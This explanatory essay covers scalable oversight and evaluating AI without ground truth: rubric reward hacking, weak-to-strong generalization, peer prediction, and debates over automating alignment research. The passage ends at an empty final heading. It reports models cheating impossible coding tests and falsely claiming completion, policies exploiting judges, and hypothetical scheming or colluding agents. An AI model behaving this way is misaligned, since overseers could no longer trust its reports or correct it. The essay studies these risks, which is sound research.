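Using two judges helps only if the developer does more than average their scores. In *Judging the Judges*, a policy trained on the average of two judges' scores reached 0.307 on a medical benchmark, while one trained on the better judge alone reached 0.338. Ignoring the roughly 5% of outputs on which the judges disagreed most raised the two-judge result to 0.347. Developers can measure disagreement without knowing which judge is right. However, the researchers used benchmark results to choose how much disagreement to tolerate, and outputs that both judges overrate stay in the training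 data.

Yang and colleagues vary the rubrics by removing a random part of each one at every training step, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. With about half of the criteria removed, the second judge's score in science fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. The method is simple, takes almost no extra resources and needs no outside check. But it only reduced the decline, and it can't make up for a criterion that nobody included in the rubric.

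**Early stopping.** If quality peaks and then falls, a developer can stop training at the peak, and a good second judge shows roughly where that is. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric provided, and the developer measures how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. Under the weak judges, the difference stopped shrinking midway through training, and in all four runs the best point by this measure was within 100 steps of the best point by the panel's scores.

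This signal is the most promising of the countermeasures for tasks that nobody can check, because it depends only on the policy's own probabilities. But the researchers confirmed that it works by comparing it with the panel, and a developer with an ungrounded task would have to assume that the relationship carries over. The signal also measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric. Under the strong judges, it kept improving until the end of training, although the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers.

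## Substitutes for a missing ground truth

Better judges, varied rubrics and early stopping can slow the exploitation of a judge, but a developer still needs some evidence that the judge's verdicts are right. When no check exists for the task itself, four kinds of evidence might substitute: results on related, checkable tasks, coherence among answers, scoring rules that reward honesty, and answers that an expert already has or that arrive later.

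### Transfer from checkable tasks

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested what they called weak-to-strong generalization. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of a future system that people can't supervise well. The small model labelled a set of examples, with some mistakes. The researchers trained the large model on those labels, then checked its answers against the correct ones.

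They measured success as performance gap recovered (PGR), which AI research agents have since been set to improve:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% after training on correct labels and 81% after training on the supervisor's labels. The PGR is then 21/30, or 70%. A PGR of 0% means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as it would with correct labels. The ratio is unreliable when the gap is small. If the supervisor scored 60% and the strong model scored 62% with correct labels, a one-point error in measuring the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels would move the PGR by 50 percentage points.

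When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% with an added reward for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the weaker model's labels. But on the task closest to reward modeling, predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, strong models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

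The strong model must already represent the right concept, and that concept must be easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. A consistent preference for long answers is easy to learn, unlike random errors. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be particularly easy for future models to imitate. Goel and colleagues later found that larger models again outperformed their teachers, with bigger gains where the two models' knowledge differed more.

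Developers can also train on easy examples with reliable labels and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a simple detector on statements about which of two numbers is larger. The detector reads a language model's internal activations and gives a truth score. They then used it to tell harmless computer commands from malicious ones. It ranked a harmless example above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 50% for guessing.

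Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, applies the idea to the judge. For subjective work such as creative writing, the model compares pairs of its own responses against rubrics. Moonshot keeps training this judge on the policy's latest attempts at verifiable tasks, hoping that its subjective verdicts will improve too. Unlike a frozen reward model, the judge can keep up with the policy. But it could get much better at checking arithmetic without becoming a better judge of fiction. Moonshot's benchmark scores are for the finished model, so they don't show how much this step contributed.

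The search-query project in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* includes a checkable part in its reward. The reward for each rewritten query is a weighted average of a judge's rubric score and a computed score for how highly the search engine ranks passages containing the answer. A query that scores well only with the judge therefore can't get the full reward. This works for search because finding the right passage is most of what makes a query good. A philosophical essay has no comparable checkable part, since its spelling and citations can be correct even when its argument is bad.

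Bowkis and colleagues explain why it is hard to show that skills learned on a training proxy, an easier task that developers can score, transfer to the true task. The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent could become very good at predicting those results even if the tests don't measure honesty. To measure how well the skill transfers, developers would have to score the true task, but they use a proxy because they can't score it.

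Bowkis and colleagues suggest either understanding generalisation well enough to predict transfer, or finding a better way to evaluate the true task. Nobody can yet predict transfer reliably, and recursive reward modeling was itself meant to provide better evaluation.

### Coherence among answers

A developer without labels can still ask whether a model's answers fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a whole set of examples by searching for the labels that maximise

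U = α · P − I

P is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives each label after seeing all the others. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked true, and α sets the balance between P and I. Without I, the search could give every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the labels their method had produced. These models marked solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, against 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. They compared chatbot replies with 68.0% accuracy, against 65.5% for models trained on crowdworkers' labels. The method was also about 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, while people were 60% accurate. It can therefore bring out abilities that human labels would miss.

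They also designed a task that the method was bound to fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. Its labels were no more accurate than guesses. Coherence can bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model, but not one that only the user has in mind.

It can also bring out a falsehood. Take four statements that a physicist might have considered in 1880:

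1. Light needs a medium to travel through.
2. Light can cross completely empty space.
3. An aether fills the space between the stars.
4. No aether fills the space between the stars.

Labelling the four claims true, false, true, false produces no contradiction, and each label makes the others easy to predict. The opposite labels, which are correct, are just as consistent. Suppose a model trained only on texts from 1880 gives each label in the false set a probability of 90% and each label in the correct set 20%. The sum of the log probabilities, P, is then −0.42 for the false set and −6.44 for the correct one, while the inconsistency term, I, is zero for both. The algorithm therefore picks the false set, which affirms the aether.

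Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when coherence should track the truth. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, and compare methods that favour answers that are easy to compress given some starting beliefs. The best worst-case guarantee comes from the starting beliefs that most closely approximate the process generating the correct labels. For language tasks, the closest available approximation is usually a pretrained model. Coherence therefore makes better use of what the training data already contained but adds no new evidence about the world, so a model trained only on texts from 1880 would still be a poor guide to whether the aether exists.

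Qiu and colleagues also connect their theory with reflective equilibrium, the philosophical practice of revising principles and judgements about particular cases until they agree. Some philosophers think moral beliefs can't be justified in any better way. If they are right, coherence is part of the standard for moral questions and not merely a substitute for it. However, two people who start from different judgements may reach different coherent views, and coherence gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

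The experimental results are also less impressive than they looked, because the models evidently needed little more than to see what the task was. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that showing models a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the performance gap between giving a model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Relabelling the examples repeatedly and removing contradictions closed 83 to 100% of the gap.

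Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 added about ten percentage points of accuracy when the labels were correct, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original algorithm. On the chatbot replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without the correct labels would not have known when to stop.

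Canavan and colleagues made the tests harder by adding difficulties that real tasks might also have. Adding to the prompt that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted them mainly by political leaning. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics, so their confidence couldn't be used to identify questions with no agreed answer. These experiments used no fine-tuning and an algorithm related to Wen and colleagues' that needs less computation, so they don't test the original directly. But they show how a method can do well on standard benchmarks and then fail without any visible sign.

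### Disagreement between models

A second model can sometimes detect errors that the first model makes with complete confidence. In an example from *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), a model is asked what year the United States entered the Second World War and answers "1942". A verifier model reads the answer and gives "1942" a low probability, because the right year is 1941.

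They turn this into a measure of surprise by dividing one by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives each piece of the answer. A one-word answer with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 2, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 100. They also tried measuring the verifier's general uncertainty at each point in the answer, and the simpler method of having the verifier answer the question itself and comparing the two answers.

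The table shows how often each signal ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, averaged over pairs of models where the verifier was clearly more accurate. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Benchmark | Verifier's surprise | Verifier's uncertainty | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Trivia with a source text | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
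| Trivia without a source text | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Measuring surprise takes little compute, because the verifier only has to read the answer. Across all pairs, surprise was a much better warning than the first model's own uncertainty on exam questions (0.73 against 0.60), but slightly worse on trivia without a source text (0.75 against 0.78). Comparing answers takes more compute but did better on every benchmark, especially mathematics.

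All of these signals fail when both models make the same mistake, which is common. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing. No verifier was less accurate than the model it checked, so the experiment did not test the case where people need help most, when the agent knows more than anything available to check it.

Disagreement is more useful for flagging answers that someone can investigate than as a reward. A policy trained to avoid disagreement with the verifier would learn to give conventional answers, because unusual but good ones, like AlphaGo's move 37, would score badly.

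### Scoring rules that reward honesty

If a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, a forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain gets the highest expected score by saying 70%. Calculating the score requires knowing whether it rained. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which uses another person's report in place of the observed outcome.

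Suppose Ann and Ben each read the same essays and privately decide whether the arguments are sound. Everyone knows that, of every 100 essays, both find 58 sound, both find 10 unsound, Ann alone finds 16 unsound, and Ben alone finds another 16 unsound.

Ann finds the next essay unsound. Ben agrees with her on only 10 of the 26 essays she finds unsound, or 38%. If she earned a reward for agreeing with him, she should say "sound". Peer prediction instead rewards her for making his report easier to predict:

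score = log₂(chance of Ben's report given Ann's report / usual chance of Ben's report)

Ben finds 26% of all essays unsound, but 38% of those that Ann finds unsound. If Ann finds an essay unsound and says so, she scores 0.56 when Ben agrees and −0.27 when he doesn't, for an expected average of 0.05. If she lies and reports "sound", she scores 0.08 when Ben says "sound" and −0.27 when he says "unsound", for an expected average of −0.05. She therefore expects a higher score from honesty, even though she expects Ben to disagree.

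Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The organiser doesn't need to know how opinions relate. Answers score well if they are more common than people predicted. Suppose 60% of respondents say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the average prediction was 75%. "Yes" scores log₂(60/75), or −0.32, while "No", the correct answer, scores log₂(40/25), or 0.68. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg often expect others to get it wrong. Prelec proved that if there are enough respondents and they share the same background beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change.

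Honesty may not be the only equilibrium. If Ann and Ben both call every essay sound without reading any, they each score 0.08 every time, and neither gains by changing alone. Honest reports earn them an average of only 0.02, a quarter as much.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a later version of peer prediction to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another model's answer. The second model's reward is the increase in log probability. The expert is rewarded for accurate predictions, so it has an incentive to learn when every model always gives the same empty answer. Once it has, seeing one model give that answer doesn't help it predict another's, and the reward for this kind of agreement falls to zero.

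If all the models share the same beliefs about how their answers relate, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty remains an approximate equilibrium when beliefs differ, provided there are enough models and experts and their beliefs come from the same population. Neither theorem covers models that collude.

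The theorems also assume that each model can report only on its private answer, but real models can detect many other features of an essay. Suppose half of the essays are long, and Ann and Ben agree to say "sound" for long ones and "unsound" for short ones. They would always match and earn 1 point per essay, about 50 times as much as they would for honest opinions about the arguments. Models trained on similar data might come to rely on such a feature without any agreement.

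In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers. Training it on peer prediction scores restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter judge model worked less well. In separate tests, judge models did worse than chance at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked well when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

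This is encouraging evidence that a weak evaluator can discourage a strong model from lying. But only one of the four models that supplied answers for the training experiment had instructions to deceive, so the honest answers came from a majority. The questions also had known answers, and competent models tend to agree on such questions because they answer them correctly. Peer prediction elicits what participants believe, and honest participants can be wrong, as physicists in 1880 were when they believed in the aether.

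### Borrowed and delayed answers

Developers can avoid these problems by testing evaluators on questions whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a finished research project and seeing how well it continues the work. The project must have finished after the model's training data ends, or the model may have already learned the result in training. Published projects are also an unrepresentative sample, because researchers are less likely to write up unsuccessful ones.

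Sandwiching uses tasks that experts can judge and novices can't, so it doesn't show whether an assistant can help an expert go beyond what any expert knows.

Experiments usually produce results much sooner than most forecasts can be checked. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this speed to measure how well models choose experiments. It contains eight open-ended machine learning problems. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each problem serves as the standard.

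The study compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If an expert needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A hidden test set showed whether the choices of experiment had worked, even though choosing a good experiment may look like a matter of taste.

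Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems to be easy to score, then tested how much this mattered. In modified versions of four problems, they told the model that a score existed but not how they calculated it. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score available, which put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. The design is still useful for studying ungrounded tasks, because it withholds the score from the agent while letting the researchers use it. Both models usually built their own tests, but Claude Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

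The researchers also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. The best models closed about half of the gap between the error from simply repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows. Developers could train models on many such predictions, but any benefit for long-range forecasts would again depend on whether the skill transfers.

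TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can pick one worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this by having models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the models' choices were compared with the opinions of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

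Baig and colleagues needed discussion and filtering to get even that much agreement. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons. After they discussed them in pairs, separate pairs agreed on 68% of the comparisons they felt strongly about. The final benchmark also kept only proposals with clearly different scores. Some of the early disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and discussion corrects those. But a model that reached 77% would have learned what these researchers prefer, and they could still be wrong about which projects would succeed.

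### Matching substitutes to tasks

How much each substitute helps depends on what the task lacks. The table applies the substitutes to the five cases used earlier to explain what it means to lack an empirical ground.

| Task | Transfer | Coherence and disagreement | Peer prediction | Borrowed or delayed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Helps with plot errors, less with taste | Find contradictions, not dullness | Can elicit readers' honest opinions | Good: the user can read some books in full |
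| Informal proof | Good: formally checked proofs are close | Useful if the models' errors differ | Rarely needed | Good: solved problems and proof checkers |
| Forecast for 2050 | Possible from short-term questions, but unproven | Find probabilities that contradict each other | Honest forecasts can share a mistake | Too late for training |
| Philosophical argument | Logic may transfer, judging premises may not | May be part of the standard | Rewards honesty, not insight | Expert opinion on quality only |
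| Assessment of a more capable AI system | Uncertain, and dangerous to test directly | Weak if assessor and system share errors | Vulnerable to collusion | Older systems, which may behave differently |

Developers could combine several substitutes and hope that their weaknesses differ. Canavan and colleagues tried this by training detectors both on easy labelled examples and on the consistency of answers to hard ones. They also tried combining many detectors into one. Some combinations resisted misleading features better than the separate methods did, but none worked reliably on all the harder tests.

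## A test case: AI systems that do alignment research

Developers who hope to automate AI safety work face the hardest of these five cases. They want AI systems to work out how to make a more capable system safe, and somebody has to judge that research before anyone has seen how the new system behaves after release. Leike wrote in 2022 that recursive reward modeling only had to scale far enough for people to supervise such research.

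Bowkis and colleagues argue that people could release a dangerous system they believe to be safe, even if none of the AI systems doing the research tries to deceive them.

### How convincing research could mislead

In one plan for using AI systems to do alignment research, Agent 0 and a group of human researchers study how to align Agent 1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developers release Agent 1, which helps assess Agent 2, and so on, with the agents doing more of the work each time. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so that the research it has to do is never far beyond its abilities.

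Bowkis and colleagues assume that Agent 0 is not scheming. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because the developers would then know they had failed. Their argument about the remaining danger has six steps:

1. Developers need an assessment that shows low risk and is calibrated, so that of 100 systems given a 1% chance of scheming, about one schemes.
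2. Producing it involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. The research and the assessment will therefore contain systematic errors that reviewers miss.
4. Reviewers will find these errors harder to spot in AI research than in human research.
5. Developers can't rely on experience to correct the errors, because they might release a misaligned system before finding them.
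6. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and nobody has a training method known to achieve that.

One fuzzy task is interpreting measurements. Researchers can test whether a model answers a set of questions honestly, or whether a detector catches a weaker model that they trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how far the result applies to a more capable system in situations that no test covered. Another fuzzy task is combining many such results into a single probability. Even work that seems crisp involves smaller judgements. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to choose what to look for, how to build the test and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

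Bowkis and colleagues' evidence that models make such errors comes from tasks where the errors are fairly easy to see. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. Researchers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures show that models from early 2026 often presented failed work as finished, but they don't measure how often the models' research contained errors that everyone missed.

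Human research contains mistakes too, so the risk depends largely on how agents' mistakes compare with human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts its test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test might see the name. Agents can also produce papers faster than people can read them carefully. If agents start inventing their own measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect every later project that optimises against it. Eventually, agents' arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot follow.

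The file name is the least troubling of these examples, because a reviewer who notices it can add a check for it. The effect of training on approval is much more serious, because it applies to any kind of mistake that reviewers miss. Experiments also directly support this effect, since standard RLHF made people approve more wrong answers about stories and more faulty programs.

In physics, later experiments usually expose mistaken judgements. Bowkis and colleagues note that this works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify, and that a field can lose credibility as well as gain it. They write that, at any given moment, most alignment research could be right or most of it could be wrong, and researchers might be unable to tell which. Developers get fairly safe feedback by testing their methods on weaker systems, but much of the disagreement is about how well those results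 apply to stronger ones.

### Judgements that remain after the task is split

Recursive reward modeling is one method that might train agents to do fuzzy tasks well. Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections to it, which they also apply to debate and iterated amplification.

One problem is that splitting up an evaluation may leave parts that are themselves fuzzy. For example, an evaluator may have to judge how relevant an experiment on a model organism (a model deliberately trained to have some flaw) is to whether the next agent is scheming.

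Suppose researchers train a small model to hide a goal and build a detector that finds the goal in 95% of tests. An assistant could confirm that they ran the tests properly and got the statistics right. Two experts could accept all of this and still disagree about how much the result matters. One might think hidden goals look much the same however they arise. The other might think a goal planted by researchers is far easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training. If the user sides with the wrong expert, the whole assessment could be wrong.

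According to Bowkis and colleagues, current methods assume that one person can give a clear, correct answer to each such question. Developers could improve the answers by choosing and training judges carefully, or by using a structured process such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to be insufficient because human judgement is fundamentally limited.

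This objection limits the method without refuting it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a task is still useful if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but they say it is an open question how far this holds for alignment research. The experts in the example have at least narrowed their disagreement to one question, which further experiments might partly answer.

### Ten favourable studies

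The other objection is that current methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. In debate, an agent breaks a claim into a deductive argument, and the conclusion holds if every step does. A safety assessment instead combines many probabilities, and the same mistake may affect several of them.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading, and an assessment that treats them as independent will be overconfident.

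An illustration with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the developers start out thinking that a system is equally likely to be safe or scheming. Each study is certain to come out favourable if the system is safe, and has a 50% chance of doing so if it is scheming. All ten come out favourable. If the studies are independent, a scheming system had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing these results, so

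P(scheming) = (1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption shared by all ten studies is false, in which case they would all come out favourable regardless. A scheming system then had a chance of 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 10.1%, of producing these results, so

P(scheming) = 0.101 / 1.101 ≈ 9%

The risk is more than 90 times as high as the developers would think if they treated the studies as independent, although every study may have reported its own results correctly. More studies of the same kind barely help:

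| Favourable studies | Risk if independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9% |

Using studies that rest on different assumptions reduces the risk much more than adding studies that share the same one. If five of the ten studies depend on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently has a 10% chance of being false, the remaining risk is about 1.6%.

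Comparing studies in pairs may not reveal that their errors are dependent. Suppose each of three studies has a 50% chance of being wrong, the first two err independently, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. The errors in any two studies are then independent, yet all three studies are wrong 25% of the time instead of 12.5%. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that the dependence can change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

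An assistant trained by recursive reward modeling could help with part of this by reading the ten papers and reporting that they all make the same assumption, which the user could quickly confirm. But the user would still have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false. If that chance is 1%, the risk is about 1%, and if it is 30%, the risk is 23%. When experts disagree about the estimate, the user must again make a contested judgement, and whether the system looks safe depends on it.

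Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to make progress. One is to use Bayesian networks, diagrams with which safety engineers already record how pieces of evidence depend on one another, though someone has to know about a dependence to draw it. Researchers could also test agents on forecasting sets of related events, where the outcomes show whether the agents combined the evidence correctly. Finally, an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would be scored by how well a second agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would then have much less to read, but if the original research depended on a false assumption, even a perfect summary would depend on it too.

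### Leike's case for measurable research

Leike was more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, four months before the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. He had been nervous early in 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and lying. But in automated audits, each of Anthropic's new models that year did better than the last, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Fairly simple changes to training had worked. After Anthropic added examples, prompts and artificial reward-modeling data aimed at one kind of misbehaviour, models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards showed essentially none of it in tests.

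He described this as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. Once they can't, he wrote, researchers will be trying to raise a score on a test they cannot inspect and only partly trust. He called this the hard problem of alignment and said it was unsolved.

His group's lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks gave him little reason to think otherwise. He guessed that the group struggled because the tasks it had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If he was right, the result is less discouraging for other fuzzy tasks.

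Alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, but Leike did not think this ruled out automating it, because researchers had made progress measurable in many parts of the field. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures progress on scalable oversight and on learning from weak supervisors. Automated audits measure how well a finished model behaves, and automated attacks test the safeguards around it. For other areas, he suggested writing a careful rubric, having agents optimise against it, and revising it until they could not easily exploit it and produced something interesting instead.

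One reader objected that PGR was the wrong thing to measure because anyone can compute it, but it does not capture the hard problem. This seems right as a warning against reading too much into a high score. PGR requires correct labels, so researchers can calculate it only on tasks where they already know the answers. The rubrics have a similar limitation. Somebody has to notice that an agent has exploited a rubric before they can revise it, and in earlier experiments that took a second judge or a human reader.

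Leike's other reason for optimism was that people could leave the task of aligning a superintelligence to an AI system. The system would need to be as good as they are at alignment research, and they would need to trust it more than themselves to do it well. He expected people to be able to understand its work, since it would be in their own field. If humans could eventually solve the problem, the system could too, and much faster.

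Leike proposed two ways to compensate if the system lacked a good sense of which projects are worth pursuing. Developers could train it on examples of good choices. They could also have it try many ideas, including ones an expert would reject, keep the interesting results and repeat them several times. Even without these methods, automating the engineering would free up much of his group's time, because choices that depend on taste took up only a small part of its working day. By then Claude was writing almost all of the group's research code. In an informal poll, the group's managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

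The working time that automation saves is good evidence that it makes researchers more productive, but weaker evidence that the remaining judgements are unimportant. A researcher may take only five minutes to decide that a test on a small model applies to a large one, yet the whole conclusion may depend on that decision. Repeating an experiment can show that the result was not luck, but it can't show that the experiment measures the right thing.

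### The exchange about correlated errors

The most substantial criticism under Leike's post came from Pfau, apparently the Jacob Pfau who later co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. He shared Leike's optimism that AI would speed up alignment research, but thought Leike had focused on whether models could make good fuzzy judgements on average, when the greater danger was that they would all make the same mistakes.

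Pfau argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have excellent judgement. If one model or a few closely related ones do most of the research in a field, this mutual correction may stop working. Leike agreed that this was worth worrying about. He expected a period in which agents did more and more of the work while people still evaluated the important results. When people noticed a recurring mistake, they could change the agents' instructions to avoid it.

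This answer covers the mistakes that people notice, but it does not help with assumptions that the reviewers share with the agents. Agents trained on human writing and approval are likely to share many of the reviewers' assumptions.

Pfau also doubted that anyone could separate the fuzzy judgements from the rest of the work and check them. An agent writing research software makes dozens of them, such as what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to mention, and checking them all would take too much effort. Leike replied that most of these judgements arguably don't matter very much. But he called the difficulty of getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points, and said he would love to see more people working on it.

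Both can be right, because a reviewer still has to find the few judgements that matter. If a paper contains 50 judgements and only one could overturn its conclusion, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 10% chance of checking that one. An assistant that could reliably pick it out would be very useful, and recursive reward modeling is a reasonable way to try to train one. But researchers would need papers with known mistakes to test whether the training had worked.

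Pfau and Leike also disagreed about whether good judgement would last as models improved. Pfau pointed out that models learn how formal proofs relate to plain-language explanations from examples where people wrote both. He said that as models move beyond what people have done, there will be fewer such examples, and training will depend more on people's preferences. Leike answered that a human-level researcher doesn't need to go far beyond human ability, so developers can collect data from alignment researchers doing the same job. The automated researcher would then work out how to go much further.

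Pfau's last reply was that agents might soon be too good in ways nobody could explain. An agent that produces many papers' worth of work in a week will develop a sense of what is productive, as an experienced scientist does, and such intuitions are hard to put into words. Developers must then either let the agent follow its intuitions or accept slower research. This is a problem for Leike's claim that people will understand a human-level researcher, because people might follow every experiment it runs without knowing why it chose those experiments over others.

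### Automating the empirical work first

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, such as experiments on how models behave after different kinds of training, which would postpone the worst of these problems. People can evaluate this research much as they evaluate biology or physics, so he expects it to be about as hard to automate as those sciences. He would then use the automated researchers to improve people's ability to evaluate conceptual work, which nobody can test before they need to rely on it.

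Carlsmith's first target is what Leike in 2022 called an alignment "minimum viable product", a system that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build this system first, and they would then have much faster researchers for the rest of the work.

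He distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of what they know about the professors who wrote it. Similarly, a developer may have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but lack such evidence about an AI system. This makes it riskier to assume that people who can judge human research can judge AI research equally well.

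Automated researchers could help with both kinds of evaluation. They could run many experiments on methods such as recursive reward modeling and debate, including variants that no person has thought of. They could also study how behaviour learned on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, examine models' internal workings, and look for signs of scheming. If people understood these things well enough, they might reasonably trust a system's conceptual work without being able to check it directly.

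Carlsmith does not assume that the experiments will succeed. He doubts that a huge team of crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if the task were split into small parts and AI systems debated it for them. Physicists might have just as much trouble evaluating superhuman string theory. But he only needs these methods to work for research at the level of top experts, which should be substantially easier.

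He also concedes that experiments on oversight are harder in subjects like philosophy, where correct answers are difficult to obtain and experts disagree about quality. Researchers can study the methods on other subjects and hope that the lessons carry over, but nobody can yet predict that kind of transfer. Evidence about the process is also limited, because even if researchers could show that a system was giving its honest opinion of a philosophical argument, they would still need a reason to think the opinion was right.

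This order still seems the most sensible. Each improvement in evaluation is useful even if the last step never succeeds, and developers would learn from a clear failure not to rely on the method. Carlsmith adds that companies have a financial incentive to improve evaluation, because they also need it for AI that can cure cancer or devise business strategies. He cautions that their solutions may come too late for alignment, and that mistakes in those fields may do less damage than mistakes in alignment.

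Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. He accepts that any safety case for the first human-level researcher is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that this won't require major new ideas or much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues also expect people to make the most important judgements at first, but they are much less confident than he is that people will make them well. The calculation with ten studies shows how a conscientious group could go wrong even when no new ideas are involved.

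### What automated researchers have done so far

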